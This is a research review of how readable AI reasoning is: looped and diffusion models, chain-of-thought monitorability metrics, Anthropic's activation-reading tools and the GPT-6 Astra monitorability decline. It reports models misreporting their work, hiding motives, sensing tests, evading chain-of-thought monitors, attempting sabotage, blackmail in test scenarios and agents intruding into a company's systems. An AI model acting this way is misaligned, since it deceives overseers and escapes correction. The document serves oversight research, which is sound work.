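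*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) summarises a study by Blayney and colleagues, who found that each layer in a looped model tends to settle into its own stable state, so the model repeats the same cycle of activations. This fits the finding that different layers need different lenses. It also suggests that once the cycle has settled, further loops add little that a researcher needs to read.

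*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) presents this settling as an advantage of loops over written reasoning, because researchers can measure whether a looped model's state has stabilised and sometimes repair it if it hasn't. The evidence comes mostly from very small models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. A developer could use this measurement to check that a model has finished computing, but not to find out what it has concluded or why.

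### The DiffusionGemma audit

By far the largest model in this research is DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's text diffusion model, with 26 billion parameters. Engels and colleagues assessed its transparency in four ways. Besides opaque serial depth and monitorability, they examined two further properties:

- Variable transparency is whether people can understand what the model passes from one step to the next.
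- Algorithmic transparency is whether people can work out how the model got from one step to the next and arrived at its answer.

Because the model's depth depends mainly on whether people can read the vectors it passes between steps, the audit turned on variable transparency. The way the model makes these vectors gave the researchers a good starting point. Each one is a weighted average of token embeddings:

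s = softmax(ℓ) · W_E

where ℓ holds the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns them into probabilities, and W_E is the table of embeddings. Everything in s therefore comes from a list of probabilities attached to ordinary tokens. Coconut's vectors come straight from the last layer and have no such list behind them.

The list contains a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a model could still hide almost any information in the small probabilities. The researchers removed this possibility by flattening all but the leading probabilities, keeping either the top eight tokens or those with a probability above 3%. The model's scores did not fall.

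The researchers also tested whether the surviving tokens were meaningful. Using 800 prompts from real conversations, they checked whether each token matched, or was similar in meaning to, a word within ten positions of it in the final output. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens passed even at the first step. Keeping eight tokens left many more unexplained, because once one word is highly probable, the other seven are close to arbitrary. The researchers think the unexplained tokens are probably noise but cannot rule out that they carry hidden reasoning, so the 3% threshold provides stronger evidence.

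The model still worked after the researchers cut off the unreadable part of the channel, which is stronger evidence than a successful decoding alone. This kind of evidence was missing for Coconut and CODI. However, DiffusionGemma as released still passes on the full vectors, so a developer who wanted a guarantee would have to run the restricted version. The result also depends on the averaging step, which keeps the vectors close to word embeddings.

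To measure monitorability, Engels and colleagues used tests developed by Melody Guan and colleagues. Some tests add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether a monitor can tell from the output that the addition had an effect. Others use problems that only certain methods can solve and check whether the monitor can identify the method. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less and shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor.

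The comparison may still overstate how easily DiffusionGemma can be monitored. The model drafts 256 tokens at once and writes longer answers one block after another. Most answers in these tests were much longer than one block, so reasoning that ran from block to block passed through finished text, as it would in an ordinary model. The researchers also had to leave out several tests in which at least one model did not react enough to the change in its prompt. In the one available test of actual misbehaviour, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so the monitor had nothing to catch.

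### When the order of the text is not the order of the reasoning

DiffusionGemma differed most from an ordinary transformer in algorithmic transparency. An ordinary model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after an answer cannot have influenced it. DiffusionGemma can revise any word in its draft at any step, so a later explanation could have influenced the answer.

Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step, its draft contained the wrong answer, 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further down and changed the 9 to 8. The reasoning produced the corrected answer, although in the finished text it looks like a justification added afterwards. When the model wrote code, it often settled on the main logic before filling in the variables that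 appear earlier in the program.

At an earlier step in the square-number problem, the draft mixed two versions of the same sentence, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer, so all the later words were one position apart in the two versions. The model held both versions at once before settling on one. These versions differed mainly in spacing, but the researchers find the ability somewhat worrying because a future model might hold several different lines of reasoning in the same way. A monitor could read the probable words at each position and still struggle to tell which ones belonged together.

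The clearest example of reasoning missing from the final answer came from a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones. The researchers asked the model to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. On some attempts, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms stopped changing. A monitor could read the 3 in the intermediate drafts without any special tool, but would miss it if given only the finished text.

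These are selected examples, and the researchers leave open how often such behaviour occurs. Recording the drafts would take few resources and would let developers of diffusion models keep evidence that is missing from the final text, including the order in which the model wrote the words.

### Testing whether the tools transfer at scale

Most of this evidence comes from very small models. Both Wang and colleagues and Nagaraj and colleagues compared features in models with 70 to 160 million parameters. Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, is more than 1,400 times as large as the biggest of these. The most careful work on latent chains used models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer and chains of six vectors, whereas the worry about neuralese is about chains of thousands of vectors. DiffusionGemma is closer to a realistic size, but it turned out to do little reasoning in its vectors.

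A decisive experiment would need several models with tens of billions of parameters, trained on the same data to about the same ability. One would be an ordinary transformer, and the others would use a recurrent state, loops or a latent chain of thought. All of them would go through long reinforcement learning on hard problems. The model with a latent chain of thought would have to learn without written solutions, because training on such solutions may be why the vectors in today's models are readable.

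A separate team would then give some copies of each model a hidden goal, such as inserting a subtle security flaw into code for certain customers, and leave other copies unchanged. This would extend the exercise Amodei described, in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw. The auditors would have equal time and computation for each architecture and would see only activations, so they could not rely on what the model wrote. They would have to identify the copies with a hidden goal, describe the goal, and predict how the model's behaviour would change if they removed the activations they held responsible. The experiment would also need copies with the recurrence or latent chain disconnected. If the auditors found the same supposed plan in those copies, their tools were picking up something else.

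If the auditors found the hidden goals equally well in every architecture, with few false alarms, developers could reasonably expect today's methods to keep working after a change of design. If they found features for words and topics everywhere but missed the hidden goals in the recurrent and latent models, the tools would work on those models without providing the understanding that makes them useful for safety. If they also missed the goals in the ordinary transformer, the methods would not yet be good enough for the architecture they were designed for.

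## Whether ordinary transformers stay readable as they grow

Developers can make a transformer harder to read just by enlarging it or training it for longer, even if its design stays the same. The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from OpenAI, which has measured how well monitors can use written reasoning, and from Anthropic, which has built new tools for reading the activations of its Claude models.

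### How to score a monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, came out of OpenAI in December 2025 and describes 13 evaluations, including the ones that Engels and colleagues used on DiffusionGemma. In each, a monitor, usually the model GPT-5 Thinking, reads another model's output and tries to detect a particular property of its behaviour. To mark the monitor's answers, the researchers need to know what the model really did. They have three ways of finding out:

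- Intervention evaluations change the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, the researchers might add a note that a Stanford professor chose option D.
- Process evaluations use maths and physics problems with only a few known methods of solution. Experts list the methods, and the monitor has to find signs of one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
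- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If a model passes the tests for an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this.

Interventions are the hardest to score, because the model might have chosen D without the note. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the note and 85% of the time with it. The note must then account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor the full score for sensitivity if it flags at least that share.

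Their overall score is, in its basic form,

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Process evaluations use only the TPR, because a model can apply a valid method and still get the answer wrong through a slip in arithmetic.

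This score does not depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of bad answers and 99% of good ones. Its g-mean² is 0.98 whether half of all answers are bad or only one in 1,000 is. But 99% of its alarms are correct in the first case and only about 9% in the second, because there are so many more good answers to misjudge. A high score therefore does not mean that a company could act on every alarm.

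### Longer reasoning and more training

Models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote more. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Guan and colleagues see the second result as a guide to how much monitors could still detect if models reasoned in neuralese.

In most of the misbehaviour tests, the monitors seemed to miss only cases that the researchers had probably mislabelled. The exception was a set of tasks that models could not complete because a tool or an image was missing. Some models claimed to have finished anyway, and their reasoning gave no sign of the lie. Such a lie takes almost no planning, so the model does not need to write anything down. Korbak and colleagues conceded this gap in their argument from necessity.

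Reinforcement learning did less damage to monitorability than many people had feared. The researchers followed two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, in which OpenAI did not directly reward the style or content of the reasoning. On average, monitorability rose early in both runs and then mostly held steady, although it fell considerably for a time in the middle of the Codex Max run. It largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning, so it could drop if a company penalised long reasoning to save money. Two runs at one company are also weak evidence about much larger runs.

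The researchers also deliberately caused declines to check whether their tests would detect them. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score dropped sharply, at first because it wrote much less, and later because it filled its reasoning with single words such as "Weasel". They penalised another model for mentioning three topics, including cheating on its training tasks. Only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, and it was small. The researchers suspect that the topics rarely came up in training, so the penalty had little effect. But the result also suggests that a company could miss a narrow change unless it happened to test the affected behaviour.

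### Why a smaller model may be easier to monitor

A larger model may need its written reasoning less, so OpenAI also tested how size affects monitorability. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. OpenAI trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding problems, then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at settings where the models were equally capable.

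In general, a small model that reasoned for a long time could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The small model needed more total computation because it wrote many more tokens. If a developer used that extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, the large model would be slightly more capable than the small one but harder to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing the small model.

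OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results. The comparison also does not account for how long customers would have to wait. If only the largest model can do a task, the developer cannot use a smaller one instead.

If companies use larger transformers mainly to do the same work with less text, monitors will have less to read, even though the architecture is the same. Monitorability may hold up if companies instead use the larger models to solve harder problems with equally long reasoning.

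OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The monitor scored higher when it saw both the replies and the new reasoning behind them, especially if the original reasoning was brief. The replies alone helped less, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. Developers can limit the extra computation by asking such questions only when something looks suspicious. However, the method still relies on the models' written reasoning being honest.

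### Whether models can disguise their reasoning

In OpenAI's controllability study of March 2026, leading models followed instructions about their chains of thought at most 15.4% of the time. The 13 models tested generally understood the instructions, and OpenAI reports that they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. The low scores are therefore reassuring, because they seem to reflect a real lack of control over their reasoning.

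The researchers then tried to raise the scores. Telling models that someone was monitoring them helped slightly. An automated search for better prompts helped with the instructions used in the search, but much less with new kinds of instruction.

The advantage of larger models levelled off as size increased. Reinforcement learning on maths reduced the control shown by OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, more than tenfold. OpenAI does not know why control is so low or whether it will stay low, so these trends are a poor basis for forecasting.

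### Turning activations into sentences

Monitors that read text can only use what a model writes. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way to describe in English what a model has not written. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to study:

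- The verbaliser receives one activation vector, h, in place of a token's embedding, and writes a description of it, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor, which keeps only the earlier layers of the model, reads z and tries to recover the original vector. Its attempt is ĥ.

The researchers train both copies together to minimise the average value of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. If a description leaves out something important about the vector, the reconstructor has to guess it.

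This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, they turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, so that the verbaliser started with sensible English. To check for a private code, they also paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

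Researchers have already used the method to solve a practical problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and even before the prompt contained any obvious clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

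### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Companies use staged situations to test whether models behave dangerously. If a model recognises the test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Monitors can catch this when the model writes down its suspicion, but it may not do so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs in 16 evaluations that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They took activations from 50 random tokens in each response, and counted the response as test-aware if a description of any of these activations referred to a test. On ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as test-aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions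 while coding. In conversations with real users, the rate was below 1%.

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted the vector. When they rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, it fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations. These checks make it likely that the tool detects something real, but they do not show that a rate of 26% means the model recognised 26% of the tests, since sampling a different number of tokens would have produced a different rate.

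The tool's descriptions can also omit what the model openly writes. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 wrote that this was a test more often than the descriptions mentioned it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A developer who relied on this tool alone would have underestimated how often the model suspected a test.

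### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a method that requires fewer resources. Its title refers to a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it. The researchers looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

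Their tool, the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens, which often gives meaningless results in earlier layers because those layers represent information differently from the last one. The researchers measure how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ would alter the final layer's vectors, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix:

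J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here, norm rescales the vector, W_U is the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, including concepts it never mentions in the current one.

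For example, the researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this type, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This kind of intervention is necessary because a decoded word may be a by-product that the model never uses, as Aswal and colleagues' work on latent reasoners showed.

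Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can express. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it influences reasoning much more than that share suggests. In another set of two-step questions, the researchers used a different method to find the vector for the unstated concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside part. The rate for the outside part fell to 6% when they stopped the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

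They also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and judge whether a sentence was grammatical, but it could hardly answer two-step questions once they removed the directions from enough layers. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. It seems that a model can keep intermediate results either in its written text or in its J-space, and that it depends less on the J-space when it writes them down.

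The lens also helped show why Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in the blackmail test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's output while the model was still reading the scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for these words and other related directions, the share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in 93% of runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong, but it was less safe than its original results suggested.

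Most of these experiments used Sonnet 4.5. The researchers repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and did some of the analysis on Opus 4.6. Outside Anthropic, *J-Space*, an online article, reproduces a small example on an open model. This result makes it less likely that the basic method works only on Claude, but the article does not replicate the main findings.

### How far these tools reach

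The descriptions from natural language autoencoders let the reconstructor recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This is not the share of the model's behavior that they explain, because the figure is for one layer, each description covers a single token, and reconstructing a vector does not show how the model produced it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, a post on LessWrong, proposes adapting the method to describe what changes between two layers, but that work is still in progress.

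Descriptions also contain many false statements. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the descriptions became more informative in other ways. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. But researchers can test these patterns only on claims about the text, which they can check, and have to hope that the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

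An experiment with a known answer gives a better idea of how useful the method is. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score well with the system that rewards it in training, and to hide this motive. An automated auditor then tried to discover the motive without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts without the new tool, even when it had other interpretability tools, and still only 12% to 15% with it. Success also depended on choosing the right layer, since autoencoders trained on a later one revealed some of the model's odd preferences but never the motive behind them.

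Some of the interventions were fragile too. Editing a description to change the rhyme Opus 4.6 had planned for a poem worked only about half the time. In another experiment, the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions said even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give more odd numbers. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

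The Jacobian lens can only rank words, so its output contains fewer invented details, but it cannot show how concepts relate and may not clearly show a concept that takes several words to name. Its readings mean little in the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones. When they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as expected in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 with a stronger swap. Swaps of numbers were among the least reliable.

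Much of a model's processing bypasses the J-space, which is a more serious limit for safety. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way. The lens is therefore better suited to detecting a new plan as the model works it out than a habit that training has made automatic.

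The two tools also require very different amounts of computation. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, after preliminary training on summaries. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million tokens of output, so Anthropic does not consider the method practical for large-scale monitoring. The lens needs only one matrix for each layer, which researchers can calculate once and reuse.

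### Whether the two kinds of reading are moving together

Researchers are getting better at reading activations, though from a low base, while written reasoning has stayed about as readable as it was and could easily become less so. Most of the progress on activations comes from better tools, which researchers can apply to existing models. So far, there is no clear sign that these tools work less well on larger transformers. Exchanging concepts worked better in Sonnet and Opus than in Haiku. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the autoencoders for two Haiku models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. These comparisons are rough because the researchers trained the three autoencoders differently.

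Whether written reasoning stays readable depends more on commercial choices, such as whether a company pays for long chains of thought and leaves them out of its training targets.

Some of the reasoning that disappears from the text might then become visible in the activations. When Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order through successive layers. A monitor could use those numbers in place of written working for a sum this short, but not yet for a long plan, because a list of words such as "leverage" and "threat" does not show how the model will use them.

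Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The model then became more honest in tasks that nobody interrupted, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in its readings. If developers rewarded models for reassuring readings, those readings might no longer match the models' behaviour, just as written reasoning can stop reflecting a model's decisions when developers train it to look harmless.

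## GPT-6 Astra and the effect of recurrent depth

GPT-6 Astra is the first leading model in which a reported architecture change coincided with a measured drop in monitorability. It is the most relevant case so far, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI changed the model's training at the same time and has described its architecture only in outline.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. The technique improved Astra's performance, but it also meant that, in Astra and models like it, less of their thinking would be visible. The effect on Astra was not necessarily serious, and people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried about what would happen if developers took the technique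 further. The reported design resembles Huginn, the looped model that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025. The position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which OpenAI researchers signed, had cited that work when it warned about latent reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI answered further questions by pointing to his post. Two of Pachocki's colleagues denied that Astra is a neuralese model. OpenAI has since mentioned changes to the architecture, but has treated the limit on depth as the important fact.

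OpenAI never published GPT-4's number of layers, so Pachocki's figure is a ratio to an unknown number. If GPT-4 has 100 layers, Astra could make up to 200 layer passes for each token. With ten unrepeated layers at each end, it could do this by running a block of 90 layers twice, a block of 45 layers four times or a block of nine layers 20 times. Pachocki's statement fits all of these designs, so it limits the model's depth without revealing how many loops it uses. Outsiders have suggested three or four loops, but these are guesses. Pachocki also did not specify whether he was counting paths that run from one token to the next, which could be much longer if the loops share a key-value cache.

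### Why researchers were alarmed

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He acknowledged that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited, and that Astra would therefore still depend on its chain of thought, though less than before. He mostly feared that a company that had made a few loops work could keep adding more until the model did nearly all of its reasoning in activations.

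In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Greenblatt and the other outside investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened, which was still difficult because so many agents were involved. If the agents had reasoned in their activations, the investigators would have had to infer the agents' intentions mostly from their actions.

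Hashim reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, first responded with a string of expletives. After Pachocki replied, Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low, but still thought that monitorability was heading in a worrying direction and that other companies might go further. His colleague Thomas Larsen changed his mind more sharply. Larsen had expected misaligned AIs to leave a lot of evidence in their chains of thought, which might persuade companies and governments to act. He first thought that Astra had ended this hope, but later called the clarification "great news". Both cared more about the amount of recurrence than about whether Astra used it at all.

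Alex Mallen, also at Redwood Research, noted that even after the clarification, outsiders can't see how many loops a closed model runs, so it has become harder for them to tell whether OpenAI is being careful. Good enough tests of monitorability might make up for this, but he thinks they do not exist yet.

### Whether a loop is worse than a layer

Other researchers thought the alarm was exaggerated, because looping a model adds no more depth than stacking extra layers would. A 32-layer model that runs twice makes 64 layer passes between tokens, as does an ordinary 64-layer model. Developers have been adding layers for years without anyone accusing them of abandoning readable reasoning. The looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, since its second 32 layer passes reuse the weights from its first 32. One researcher who made this argument said it would not apply if Astra turned out to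 run the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token.

Looping may also make it easier to see where the extra depth matters. In informal tests on Ouro, a small looped model, the top prediction was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens. A monitor could concentrate on the tokens where the prediction changed, although many of those changes affected only the phrasing.

The comparison with extra layers works well for two finished models of equal depth but is less useful for forecasting. The depth of an ordinary transformer is fixed from the start of pretraining, and each added layer slows the whole run. The developer of a looped model can do most of the training with a few loops and increase the number later. Geiping and colleagues very rarely used 64 loops when they trained Huginn, yet the finished model could run that many. A company under commercial pressure could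 therefore deepen a looped model much faster than train a deeper ordinary one.

It would do so only if the extra loops helped. In published work, gains usually level off near the number of loops used in training. That number has fallen in the larger looped models, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026. This makes a rapid move to hundreds of loops less likely, but no outsider has been able to study looping at Astra's scale.

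Models of equal depth may also differ in ability. Kohli and colleagues' looped model learned to combine facts in a way that an ordinary model of the same depth never did. If the same is true of large language models, a looped model could do some kinds of reasoning internally that an ordinary model of the same depth would have to write down. The looped model might be worse at other kinds of reasoning because it stores less knowledge.

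Even a factor of two could matter, depending on how quickly silent reasoning improves with depth. One estimate, based on comparisons between open-weight models, is that increasing the number of layers by a factor of 1.3 doubles the length of problem that a model can solve without a chain of thought. If H is that length, measured by how long a human would take, and L is the number of layers, then H grows in proportion to

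L^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ L^2.6

Doubling L would multiply H by about six. The researchers have little confidence in the exact figure, because models with more layers usually differ in other ways too, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. In a separate and more reassuring rough calculation, Joey Yudelson estimates that a developer would need six to eight times as many layers to double a model's ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage. Doubling the layers would then raise that ability by only about a quarter to a third.

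Researchers also disagree about how much sequential computation is dangerous. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, thinks the limit of 100,000 sequential operations in Fabien Roger's forecasting question is too loose, and suggests a figure in the hundreds, apparently meaning layers. A model with twice GPT-4's depth would be far below Roger's limit but might be close to Irving's.

### Monitoring Astra under ordinary conditions

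OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a report on its safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company used the evaluations by Guan and colleagues to compare Astra's monitorability with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls these tests non-adversarial, meaning that it did not push the model to evade the monitor. The results depended on what the monitor could see.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
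|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at interpreting its own style of reasoning than Astra's, so part of the gap may come from the choice of monitor. That choice could not explain the main finding that Astra writes less. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often. The gap was especially large when both models ran at medium reasoning effort, because Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's.

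Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length. Astra was about as easy to monitor as Sol on SHADE-Arena, impossible coding tasks and health questions with missing evidence when both models wrote at length. Astra remained harder to monitor on two other tests, about destructive actions and patients' opinions. In these tests, OpenAI added something to the prompt that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to the addition. For example, a model might become more likely to diagnose flu because the patient suspects it, but cite only the symptoms in its reasoning.

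Astra's wording sometimes also made monitoring harder. On impossible coding tasks, it often described a workaround as a normal way to divide code into modules, while Sol was more open about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI thinks this fits with an increase in motivated reasoning, in which a model finds acceptable-sounding reasons for what it was already going to do, but does not consider it clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

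Only part of Astra's higher score for actions and final answers reflects a real improvement. That improvement was on some health and science questions, where Astra acknowledged the influences on its answers more often than Sol did. On SHADE-Arena, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding its violations, though it tried just as hard to hide them. Some of the other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

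Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends both on how often a model misbehaves and on how much of its misbehaviour the monitor catches. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved about two-thirds as often. Astra may well be better behaved, but a company cannot treat the number of flags as a direct measure of behaviour when its monitor has become less sensitive.

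### Control over the chain of thought

Astra is also far better than earlier OpenAI models at shaping its reasoning on request. OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length because short ones are easier to control. In chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about how to reason in only 1.7% of cases, Sol did so in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described reasoning models' poor control over their chains of thought as a reassuring limitation.

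Two of the examples show different abilities. In one, OpenAI asked the models to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. Astra wrote out its whole calculation that way, and a person could still follow it, so Astra controlled the form of its reasoning without losing any content. In the other, OpenAI asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so its written reasoning had nothing to do with how it found the answer. But recalling a fact takes very little step-by-step reasoning, and an ordinary transformer can often do it in one forward pass.

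In adversarial tests, Astra evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought more often than Sol did, but a strict monitor that also read Astra's actions caught almost every sabotage attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. This finding supports the argument from necessity, but Korbak and colleagues conceded that a model could still keep the few revealing steps in its activations.

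How many reasoning steps Astra can leave unwritten depends on its no-CoT capability, which is how well it solves problems without a written chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was much better than earlier GPT models at solving maths problems this way, with a time horizon of roughly 30 minutes. It cautioned that the estimate might be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also had too little time to finish testing how Astra behaves as an agent. If the estimate is about right, Astra can do a considerably wider range of tasks than earlier GPT models without leaving any written evidence.

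OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of its system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding in November 2026 that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The two versions did about equally well on most alignment tests, but the new one was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. Pachocki's statement about depth came two months earlier and concerned the models of that time, so it does not establish whether the improvement in evasion came with a deeper architecture.

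### Explanations that do not involve looping

OpenAI maintains that recurrence had little to do with the decline. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the company was confident that architectural changes had not caused it, and that it linked Astra's greater control to its greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who was lead author on the 2025 position paper, was working at OpenAI when it released Astra. He attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both a change of architecture and direct training on the chain of thought.

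Pachocki (2026) gives the fullest explanation in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release. He wrote that the ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. Better pretraining has also made them much more capable even without written reasoning.

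None of these reasons requires looping. Supervising messages resembles the indirect pressure that Korbak and colleagues warned about in 2025. Before Astra, Anthropic's Claude models had more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models did, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained on some of that text. If that explanation is right, a training mistake can increase control without looping.

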